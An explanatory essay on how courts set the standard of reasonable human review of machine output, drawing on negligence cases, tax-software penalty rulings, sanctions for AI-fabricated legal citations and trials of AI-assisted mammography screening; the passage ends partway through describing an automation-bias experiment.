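# How the legal standard of reasonable human review of machine output is set

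## What does the law mean by reasonable review?

Reasonable review is the level of care that the law expects from a person who checks what a machine has produced. Machine output is any result from a machine that a person has to check or act on, such as the suspicious spots that software marks on an X-ray, an autopilot's steering commands, a program's sorting of a company's documents for a lawsuit, or a language model's draft of a letter refusing an insurance claim. The reviewer is the person whose job or legal duty is to check that output.

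Statutes seldom specify how long a reviewer must look or how many errors they may miss. Judges and juries mostly decide this using general rules that earlier judges made for doctors and ships' masters. Rulings on newer software are still scarce, and the Law Gazette reported in July 2026 that few cases about harm from AI had reached the English courts. Congress has set no general standard in the United States. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts there to piece one together from industry practice, companies' own policies, voluntary frameworks and expert witnesses.

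### Negligence

Someone harmed by a poor review will often sue in negligence, the branch of civil law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused damage and that the damage was foreseeable, so a careless review that causes no damage does not support a claim. *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists these requirements for England, and American courts use much the same ones.

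In Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), the trial lawyer Rick Wagner imagines a health insurer that uses software to flag claims for extra scrutiny. The insurer officially calls the tool advisory and tells staff to review each flagged claim independently. But the staff have heavy caseloads, managers rate them on efficiency, and anyone who wants to ignore a flag has to write down why. Flagged claims are therefore routinely delayed or denied, and one patient with a genuine injury gets worse while waiting for treatment. Wagner thinks that calling the tool "advisory" would do little to protect the insurer in court, as would showing that no employee meant to deny care. A court would ask whether harm from delay was foreseeable and whether reliance on the software was a substantial factor in causing it. On this view, the insurer is responsible for how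 it arranged the work, whatever the individual reviewer did.

A claim can fail on causation even if the review was plainly careless. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's account of what the English rules mean for medical claims, notes that a patient must establish what would probably have happened with proper care. A radiologist who carelessly missed a faint tumour did not cause the harm if a careful radiologist would have missed it too.

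### The ordinary person and the professional

The law holds most defendants to the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Jurors can judge ordinary conduct from everyday experience, but few can judge how a medical scan was read that way, so the law compares professionals with their peers.

The English version of the standard comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor who does what "a responsible body of medical men" in the same field would accept as proper is not negligent, even if most doctors would have done something else. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same rule in 2002, reasoning that judges can understand medical arguments but are poorly equipped to decide between them.

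Taken alone, *Bolam* would protect any practice that enough respected professionals supported. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, narrowed it forty years later in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (Browne-Wilkinson, 1997). The case concerned a two-year-old who went into hospital with croup and suffered catastrophic brain damage when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. Judges may now reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. The experts have to show that they weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible view.

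That check has limited force. Timms' *Clinical Negligence* recounts that the Lords found the defence experts' views in *Bolitho* logical, and the doctor won. *The Bolitho Burden* (2018) discusses a case from that year in which the Court of Appeal stressed that such challenges will seldom succeed, and that a judge should not ordinarily call a clinical decision illogical without expert evidence that it is. So a radiologist who gave machine output only a brief look would need colleagues to testify that responsible radiologists do the same, and to give a better reason for it than habit. Clyde & Co expect *Bolam* to remain the central test for clinicians who use AI. They add that a clinician who does not understand the tool, or does not properly oversee its output, risks being found negligent.

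### Custom is evidence

A test based on what colleagues do has a weakness, because a whole profession can be careless. Courts treat custom, meaning what people in a trade or profession normally do, only as evidence of the standard of care. The most quoted explanation for this limit comes from a case about tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, at least three of them after receiving the morning report or something like it. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* carried only their masters' private radio sets, which were out of order. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable although only one towing line supplied its crews with radios. He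 wrote that courts "must in the end say what is required" because an entire trade may have "unduly lagged" in taking up new devices.

The case supports a little less than its fame suggests, because Hand also found that there was no custom about radios at all. Some tugs had them and some did not, so the court did not have to override a settled practice. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a brief for law students, even mentions trial testimony that radio use was almost universal. A less famous part of the ruling is more relevant to review. The barges were also unfit for the voyage. Their owner claimed to have inspected them with due diligence, but Hand replied that the examinations of the pumps, at least, were "perfunctory" and that sufficient ones would have prevented the loss.

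The Washington Supreme Court overrode a settled medical practice in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for years about trouble with her contact lenses. By the time one of them tested her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, glaucoma had destroyed nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only damages for a jury to decide, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and doctors could arrest the disease if they found it early.

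Three of the judges who agreed with the result were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical for judges without medical training to say that doctors who had taken every usual precaution had acted unreasonably, and wrote that the outcome came close to strict liability (liability without fault). In 1975 the state legislature responded with a statute that tied the standard to the skill and learning of others in the profession. Horowitz (1979) held in *Gates v. Jensen* that *Helling* was still good law. A draft of the statute had referred to the care other doctors "practiced", but legislators changed the word to "possessed", and eye doctors did possess the skill to run a simple test. A dissenting judge thought this reading defeated the purpose of the statute.

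*Gates* also revealed a weakness in *Helling*. Hunter had written in *Helling* that there was no doubt the pressure test would detect glaucoma. The evidence in *Gates* was that in the early stages a patient's pressure can swing between normal and abnormal within a day, and the dispute was over two further tests. Even the majority in *Gates* called *Helling* unusual. *Helling* best supports requiring checks that take almost no time or money, carry no risk and give a clear answer, such as looking up a case that a machine has cited to see whether it exists. It is harder to require five minutes of skilled judgment on every item from a profession that does not already give it.

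American medical law has since moved some way in this direction. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that, traditionally, only professionals could set their own legal standard through their customs. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law carry weight with judges, redefined reasonable medical care as care that peers regard as competent. According to a journal abstract in the Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries may now sometimes override a custom that has fallen behind, but states are free to adopt or ignore the change, and many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

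English lawyers are having a similar argument about AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the existing law for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Browne Jacobson report that its examples include a radiologist who may be negligent for not using a very effective and reasonably priced AI cancer detector. That example raises the same problem as the tugs' missing radios.

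### The Hand formula

Hand offered a way to think about how much care is enough when no custom covers the question, or when a court does not trust the custom. He did so in another barge case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour and then cast off a line nearby. The *Anna C* and other barges broke loose, a tanker's propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had been gone for 21 hours and later made up a story to explain his absence.

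Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three variables. They are the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

The case resembles human review of machine output because the precaution in dispute was a human attendant, the bargee, who would notice when something had gone wrong. Hand did not require the bargee to be aboard at all times, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and the ruling covered only daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Hand also divided the damage by cause. The men on the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so the barge's owner recovered in full for the collision. A bargee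 on board could have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

Hand put no figures into the formula, so the ones in this example are invented. One machine output in 100 is wrong. A quick glance costs almost nothing and misses 60% of the errors, while five minutes of checking costs $10 and misses 20%. Of the missed errors, 5% cause $200,000 of harm each, so the expected harm from each missed error is $10,000.

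| Per 1,000 outputs | Quick glance | Five-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 2 |
| Expected harm | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of checking | about $0 | $10,000 |

The five-minute check avoids $40 of expected harm per item and costs $10, so by Hand's test a reviewer who only glances is negligent. This result depends on the machine's error rate. If the machine made one error in 400 outputs, the check would avoid only $10 of expected harm per item, equal to its cost, and with a more accurate machine it would cost more than it saved. After the check, $20 of expected harm per item remains, so no further precaution that costs more than $20 per item is justified under the test.

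A claimant may also be able to prove breach but not causation. If the five-minute check catches everything a glance would, plus 40 of every 60 errors that a glance misses, a victim can argue that proper review would probably have prevented the harm. If the check missed 35% of errors instead of 20%, it would still be worth doing, because it would avoid $25 of harm for $10, but it would find only 25 of those 60. A claimant with only these figures could then prove that the reviewer was careless, but not that proper review would probably have prevented the harm.

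*Helling* roughly fits the formula. If blindness counted as a loss of $1 million, a one-in-25,000 risk would justify spending up to $40 on each young patient, and a pressure test might well cost less. This calculation assumes that the test works and that false alarms cost nothing, though neither assumption is quite true.

The formula fits some kinds of review less well. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a hospital that buys software because it picks up patterns in scans that no human eye can see. Htin argues that asking a doctor to verify the result is asking for the impossible, so B, the burden of checking, approaches infinity and the formula gives no guidance. It may be simpler to say that the check prevents nothing. A doctor who cannot see the pattern will catch no more errors in fifty minutes than in five, and the precautions worth taking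 are other ones, such as testing the software before anyone relies on it.

### Review as a condition of lawfulness

Negligence cases reach court only after someone has been harmed. In the invented example, a glance leads to harm about once in 3,300 items, so courts never hear about the other glances, which are just as careless.

The law can also require human review whether or not anyone is harmed. A rule may make a decision lawful, or a document valid, only if a person took a real part in it. If nobody did, the decision may be void or the organisation may face a penalty, even if the machine was right and nobody suffered a loss. Htin cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal to require human approval before AI acts on critical infrastructure. UK data protection law restricts some decisions about people that lack "meaningful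 human involvement", a phrase that regulators have had to define. Lawyers who put their names to court documents are in a similar position. New Law Journal's *Reviewing the rules on liability for AI harms* (2026) covers a Civil Justice Council consultation on the use of AI to prepare these documents.

The Hand formula and a statute can lead to opposite conclusions about the same review. If a machine errs only once in 1,000 outputs, the Hand formula does not require a reviewer to spend five minutes on each one. A statute that requires a person to consider every decision still requires that time, even if an employer proves that the checks cost more than they saved.

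### Checking and the appearance of checking

The glance and the five-minute check are both item-level review, in which a person examines each output. In process-level review, people design, sample and audit the system without looking at everything it produces. Item-level review is sometimes impractical. Browne Jacobson reports the taskforce's example of an auditor whose client has so many similar transactions that a human could not in practice review each one. In that example, the auditor may be negligent for not using AI to look for fraud.

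Item-level review is known to be vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire emergency. Every participant had already seen the robot malfunction, yet they all followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe one. A staged emergency is weak evidence about a radiologist at a desk, but if something similar happens there, the reviewer in the invented example would still spend the five minutes and the employer would still pay the $10, while the review would catch no more errors than a glance.

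Genuine checking is review that can find errors and change the result. Defensive ritual is review done mainly to leave a record that protects the reviewer or the employer, with little effect on errors. In Colorado Lawyer, Wagner makes a related distinction between software that assists a decision and software that in practice makes it. When software assists, the reviewer understands its limits and can overrule it. When software in practice makes the decision, a person still approves each result, but workload and performance targets have made it impractical to disagree.

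Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult a chatbot to document why they used it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor can write that note in a couple of minutes whether or not they have thought hard about the patient, and a judge who reads the file years later may find it difficult to tell whether they did.

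## When may someone rely on software without rechecking it?

People trusted software with routine work long before language models could draft a letter. Judges have said almost nothing about relying on spellcheckers, a good deal about relying on tax programs and, since 2023, a great deal about lawyers relying on chatbots.

### Spellcheckers

In 2006 the California lawyer Arthur Dudley filed an appeal brief for a former judge convicted of fixing traffic tickets. Dudley meant to write "sua sponte", Latin for "on its own motion", which lawyers use for things a court must do without being asked. The spellchecker did not contain the phrase, and a search-and-replace command replaced it with "sea sponge" at least five times. McKee (2006) reported in *Solo's Errant Spell-Check Causes 'Sea Sponge' Invasion* that the justices read that a trial court "must instruct sea sponge on any defense". Dudley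 noticed only when the client called for an explanation, and then used the reply brief to ask the court to substitute the right words. McKee mentions teasing from local lawyers but no penalty.

No court appears to have decided whether a lawyer may trust a spellchecker, though judges do penalise sloppy writing. In *Devore v. City of Philadelphia* (2004), a federal magistrate judge cut a winning lawyer's hourly rate for written work from $300 to $150 because the filings were full of typing errors. The judge based the cut on what the work was worth, not on what any program had checked.

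The silence is unsurprising, because such a mistake does the client no harm and gives nobody a reason to sue. Anyone who reads "sea sponge" in a legal brief can see the error and guess what the lawyer meant. Lawyers also have to read their own briefs, which should catch most such errors without a separate check on the spellchecker.

None of this is permission to skip rechecking, and some spelling errors are harder to see than others. A column for the Oregon State Bar warns that a spellchecker may replace a mistyped word with a real word that the writer did not intend. If "not liable" became "now liable", the sentence would still read smoothly but mean the opposite. A lawyer who sent that to the other side would probably get little sympathy for blaming the spellchecker.

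### Tax software

More than 52 million Americans prepared and electronically filed their own federal tax returns for 2016, according to *The Case Against Do It Yourself Tax Returns*, an article by the law firm Mitchell Williams. Many used software that asks questions and fills in the return from the answers.

Someone who underpays their tax owes the rest whatever the reason. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can add a penalty of 20% of the shortfall if the taxpayer was negligent, or if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax. Taxpayers escape the penalty if they show reasonable cause and good faith. The most important factor is usually how much effort they made to get the figure right. The IRS does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm, but otherwise the test is close to the one for ordinary negligence.

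Blaming tax software became popular after January 2009, when Timothy Geithner was about to become Treasury Secretary. Geithner had worked for the International Monetary Fund, which does not pay the employer's share of social security tax, and had failed to pay the self-employment tax that its American staff owe instead. He implied at a confirmation hearing that the tax program TurboTax was partly responsible. The IRS had waived the penalties. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) describes how other taxpayers then tried the same argument in the US Tax Court and lost. One of them, named Parker, had also worked for the Fund, used TurboTax and left out the same tax. The court replied that Geithner's treatment was irrelevant and that Parker had to justify their own return.

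Aileen Lam, who ran a real estate business, used TurboTax to prepare the couple's 2004 and 2005 tax returns. She claimed losses on a rental property where her father lived rent-free and listed trading losses on the form for business income and expenses. The 2004 return showed no tax due, but the couple owed $5,069. In her defense, Lam cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner. The U.S. Tax Court accepted that the mistakes were honest, but not that the Lams had acted as a prudent person would. They had not consulted a professional or looked for instructions on the IRS website. The judge repeated a line from an earlier case, that such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", and upheld penalties of about $1,900.

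Barry Bulakites argued that TurboTax had lured him into some of his deductions. A written separation agreement required him to pay his former wife $24,000 a year, and only those payments were deductible. He paid her far more, out of a wish to "do the right thing", and deducted about $70,000 in 2011 and $66,000 in 2012. In 2017 the court found his motive sincere but upheld the penalties. Mitchell Williams concludes that responsibility stays with the user unless there is evidence of a programming flaw or a wrong instruction. A couple in *Anyika v. Commissioner* (2011) blamed the program for a miscalculation, but Marr notes that they offered no evidence of one.

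Programs often never receive the fact that matters. Luis Bulas, a Florida accountant who had worked for the IRS for seven years, lost a deduction for the bathroom and hallway by his home office because his children and guests also used the bathroom. Taxgirl's *Tax Court Rules Bathroom Deduction All Wet* (2011) mentions no software in the dispute, but software would not have helped, because a program can calculate the office's share of the floor area correctly without any information about who uses the bathroom.

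In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court cancelled a $1,859 penalty against Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney who had made an error while using tax software. In 2007 his wife received interest from a trust, along with a tax form the couple had never seen before, and Olsen upgraded to a more sophisticated version of his software to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a slip that kept the amount of interest off the return. He then reviewed the return using the program's verification features and missed the omission. The judge found Olsen credible, called the error isolated and wrote that he "did not bury his head in the sand". LTA blog's *Isolated Transcription Errors and Tax Preparation Software* (2012) attributes the result to a regulation under which an isolated error in copying or arithmetic is generally compatible with good faith.

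Marr thinks the decision was wrong because the software had not failed, and Olsen knew that the income was unfamiliar, hired no professional and overlooked the missing amount when reviewing the return. These are fair points, but Olsen knew that the interest belonged on the return and tried to put it there, whereas Lam misunderstood the law and made no attempt to look it up, so rereading the return would not have helped her. The ruling is also narrow. It is not a precedent, and the judge tied it to "unique facts and circumstances", noting that Olsen's security clearance gave him a strong motive to report income properly.

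In 2022 the same court considered an error that was arguably more the software's fault than Olsen's had been. Candice Busch typed in $21,201.25 of mortgage interest. According to the couple, the program accepted only whole dollars and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. That eliminated their tax for the year and produced a refund of everything withheld from their wages. The IRS probably found the error through automated document matching, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*.

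Judge Lewis Carluzzo upheld the penalty against the Busches because they failed to review their return before filing it. In the ruling, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* (2022), he agreed that honest mistakes happen and that users may not fully appreciate a program's limits, but said "the mistaken entry is not the real problem". One of the Busches recalled not reviewing the return at all. The mistaken figure stuck out at least two columns to the left of every other number on the page, and Carluzzo thought even "a quick glance" would probably have caught it.

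A taxpayer who blames the program can do better if it really was at fault. Stanford CIS (2005) describes a company, RAC, which argued that its software had caused it to enter only $100 as its estimated tax when it asked for more time to file. The request failed, so the return and the payment were late. RAC pointed out that it would have been illogical to risk $1,513.05 in penalties to save a $125 payment. Given the company's clean filing record, the court accepted the software error as reasonable cause and cancelled all but $154 of the penalties.

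According to an article on TaxProf Blog, taxpayers can often avoid penalties by citing an accountant's or lawyer's advice, but the Tax Court had excused reliance on software in only two cases when the article appeared. Professional advice does not always protect taxpayers either. In *Woodsum v. Commissioner* (2011), a professional had left a gain off a couple's return, and the court held that the couple still had a duty to review the return. The Journal of Accountancy reports that they could not say how long they had spent on the relevant form. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, complain that courts have missed the chance to explain when reliance on software is justified, and want the Treasury to issue detailed guidelines.

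### Court papers written with AI

A language model can produce a legal citation that looks right in every detail but refers to nothing that exists. It can also cite a real case for something the judges never said. Courts have dealt with both errors under existing rules.

In US federal courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs and files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule covers people without lawyers as well as law firms that file thousands of debt claims. It prescribes no particular steps, so a lawyer with one night to respond may do less than a lawyer with a month. But looking up a case takes a minute or two, and very few circumstances would excuse skipping it.

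Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) treats a signature on a document as a personal guarantee of everything in it, including anything an AI tool contributed. The company, which sells legal research tools, based its paper on interviews with 17 judges, lawyers and technologists. Most of the legal experts among them saw no need for sweeping new rules.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, was the early case that made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline and the court questioned them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but made clear that using a reliable AI tool for help is not in itself improper.

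The American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most states have adopted in some form, said in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks a specialised tool for ideas may need to verify little. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large stack of contracts may not have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The Association accepts this process-level review for some work inside a law office. Before submitting anything to a court, however, lawyers must review the machine's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

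California's appeal courts took up the subject in 2025, after federal courts and other states' courts had commented on it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, nearly all of the legal quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, as Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reports. The California Court of Appeal (2025) found that the lawyer had missed this because "he did not read the cases the AI tools cited", and published its opinion as a warning. Under its rule, the responsible lawyer should personally read and verify every citation in a court paper, whether it came from AI or anywhere else. Two months later, in *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, another division of the California Court of Appeal (2025) relied on *Noland* when it told a second lawyer to explain why it should not impose sanctions for fabricated authority, and the lawyer could not give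 a good reason.

The California rule requires more than a quick search to see whether a case exists. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered a brief that quoted a real decision, but the quotation does not appear in that decision, which holds the opposite. The brief also cited another real case for a proposition it does not support. The court did not establish whether AI was involved, but a lawyer who only confirmed that both cases existed would have missed both errors. Reading a case properly can take half an hour, so a brief with 30 citations might need two working days. This is much more work than a one-minute search, though lawyers were already supposed to read the cases they cite.

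English judges have reached much the same position through lawyers' duties to the court. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which the High Court heard together with *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell conclude from the two cases, in *The evolving standard*, that lawyers remain responsible for whatever they put before a court. They also quote a tax tribunal's conclusion in *Elden v HMRC* (2026) that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy" of its output.

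*Cork v Smith* (2026) has the worst facts of these English cases. Lawyers relied on an insolvency rule that an AI tool had invented. The tool had displayed warnings, but nobody verified the rule properly, and someone then used AI again to try to justify the mistake. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), the supervising solicitors did not know that anyone had used AI. The judge said that lawyers "cannot outsource the process of legal research or of legal reasoning" to AI. The firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator.

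None of these rulings awarded damages to a client. A court can punish a lawyer for an invented citation even if the other side spots it at once and the case would have ended the same way. A client who sued for negligence would have to prove a loss, and other kinds of error may be more likely to cause one. The tax disputes lawyer Cécile Perrault gives the examples of a clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position, and a summary that omits an important qualification. Clumsy drafting often reveals a person's bad legal work, but AI text is usually polished even where the reasoning is poor. Perrault expects courts to ask whether a competent solicitor using the tool would have found the problem, which is harder to answer than whether a cited case exists.

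### Does one explanation cover all of this?

The decisions would make sense together if the duty to recheck grew with four things: how often the tool is wrong, how much harm an error does, how hard the error is to notice at a glance, and how cheaply someone could verify the output. This is close to the Hand formula. The main difference is that people notice some errors in the course of ordinary reading, so a separate check is useful only for the rest. The check is worth making if

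C < p × m × d × L

where C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the output is wrong, m is the share of errors that ordinary reading misses, d is the share of those that the check would find, and L is the loss from an error that gets through.

Suppose that a chatbot invents one citation in 20, ordinary reading misses 90% of the fakes, a search finds them all, and each one that reaches the court costs $2,000 in wasted time and penalties. Searching for each citation might cost $5 and would save $90 on average. A spellchecker might wrongly change one word in 5,000. If ordinary reading misses a quarter of those errors, a second proofreading finds 80% of the rest, and each error left in costs $20 in embarrassment, then proofreading a 10,000-word brief a second time saves $8, and few lawyers could do it for that little. These figures are invented, but they would have to be far off to reverse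 either result.

| Error | Easy to notice? | Cheap to verify? | Main harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sea sponge" | Yes | Yes | Embarrassment | No reported penalty |
| Busch's $2.1 million deduction | Yes | Yes | Unpaid tax | Penalty |
| Olsen's missing interest | Less so | Yes | Unpaid tax | No penalty |
| Invented cases in *Mata* | No | Yes | Misled court, wasted time | Fine |

The error rate also depends on the question. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, told Thomson Reuters that a public chatbot will probably be right about a case as famous as *Roe v. Wade* but will probably make something up if asked for a random Tennessee nuisance case. If she is right, a lawyer using such a chatbot should check its answer about the Tennessee case more carefully than its answer about *Roe*.

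The tax cases fit less well. If an error would be hard to notice, that is a good reason to check for it deliberately before filing, but it can also serve as an excuse afterwards. The Busches lost because their error was glaring, and it helped Olsen that his was an omission. These results are consistent only if the court asks whether a reasonable check would have found the error. But Olsen could have compared the return with the trust's form in about a minute, so by that test he should probably have lost. He won because the regulation gives most weight to effort, and a person can make an effort without finding the error.

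Olsen also got credit for using the program's own verification features, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* and *Cork v Smith* got none for going back to AI. A reasonable distinction is that tax software can apply fixed tests for missing or inconsistent entries, while a chatbot that has invented a case may answer a question about it the same way it produced the case, by generating plausible text. However, the tax program's tests did miss Olsen's error.

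In *Lam*, TurboTax correctly processed what Lam entered, so a more accurate program would have produced the same return. Lam needed to find out what the law allowed, which has little to do with rechecking the software. The more lenient treatment of people who rely on accountants is harder to justify, unless accountants make fewer mistakes than software or ask better questions. Perhaps they do, but the courts in these cases did not compare the two.

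If this explanation is right, the duty should also shrink as tools improve. If a chatbot invented only one citation in a million, looking one up would save less than a cent. The American Bar Association's approach could allow less checking for work inside a law office, but the rule in *Noland* could not, because it requires lawyers to read every case they cite, however accurate the tool is. The judge's remark in *Cork v Smith* about outsourcing legal reasoning also leaves little room for reducing the duty. Both courts seem to treat reading and thinking about the law as part of the job a lawyer has promised to do, as well as a way of finding errors.

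The IRS can sometimes act on machine output that nobody has reviewed. A supervisor must normally approve a penalty in writing, and in the Busches' case the IRS had to show that one had. But the U.S. Tax Court has held that the IRS does not need this approval for a substantial-understatement penalty that a computer program determines without human review. The exemption applies when the IRS sends an automated notice and the taxpayer does not reply. A couple who made the Busches' mistake and ignored the notice could therefore owe a penalty for failing to review their return, even though no IRS employee had reviewed the penalty.

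## How much checking does a radiologist owe after software has read the scan?

A lawyer can check a chatbot's citation in a minute by looking up the case, but a radiologist has to read the scan to find out whether software has read it correctly. That takes about as much work as reading it without the software. If radiologists always do a full reading, the software saves them little time. If they rely on the software and look less closely, one of them will eventually miss a tumour and have to justify it to a court.

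Very few cases have required an answer to this question yet. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Patient Safety Learning reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints of this kind in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The Council closed six of the first eight at the initial sift. Its guidance holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. This makes a radiologist answerable for a missed tumour, but it does not establish how closely they should have checked the scan.

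### Where the software enters the reading

The oldest arrangement uses computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible abnormalities, as a second reader. The radiologist first reads the scan unaided and forms an opinion, then turns on the software's marks and looks again at each marked spot before writing the report. The radiologist may add a finding after reviewing a mark, but should not dismiss one because the software left it unmarked. This process takes longer than reading without software.

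A hospital can instead show the software's marks from the start, so that the radiologist reads the scan only once. This is quicker, but nobody can tell afterwards what the radiologist would have seen without them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* identifies this as the arrangement in which software and reader interact most, and recommends that different readers' reactions be studied before hospitals adopt it.

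In triage, the software scores scans before any person opens them. The score may move an urgent scan up the queue or determine how many radiologists read it. According to the same paper, one side effect is that radiologists who read a pile in which cancer is unusually common may unconsciously change how readily they call something suspicious.

In several countries, two radiologists read every breast screening mammogram. Software can replace one of them, or it can act as a third reader whose result the radiologists do not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested the third-reader version. In that study, a mammogram went to a consensus meeting if its software score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

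The US Food and Drug Administration clears each product for a stated use. Its rule for software that marks suspicious areas covers devices that do not replace a qualified radiologist's review, and requires the labelling to describe the intended reading protocol. Its rule for triage software covers programs that alert doctors to urgent scans without removing any scan from the reading queue. A radiologist who follows such labelling still reads every scan, in the order the protocol sets out. Neither rule specifies how long the reading must take.

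A product's instructions can also count against a doctor who ignores them. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor is less justified in relying on a device when using it outside its intended scope or on patients for whom it has not been validated.

### What the trials found

Early CAD programs have a poor reputation. Imaging Technology News (2023) mentions several studies that found introducing CAD into mammography could impair radiologists' performance. Current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of images, and the evidence for them is much better.

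The most important trial is MASAI, which ran within Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

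Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, while the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. These results would be less reassuring if single readers also missed more cancers. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one.

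Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 women against 93. AusDoc's headline reported a 12% cut, which claims too much because the statistical uncertainty runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

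Large screening programmes elsewhere had similar results, although they did not randomise women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises two of them. In a German study of 463,094 women, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women for more tests in both groups. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

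A screening service that moved from two unaided readers to one reader with AI could now defend the change. Under *Bolam* it would need responsible experts to support the practice, and they could cite MASAI, a large trial. The trial does not support going from one reader to none, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. It also compared whole systems, so a court could not use it to decide how carefully a radiologist should look at a mammogram that the software has scored 2. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now studying how AI affects the radiologists' performance.

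### When the software is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias among radiologists suggests that they are not good at catching the machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

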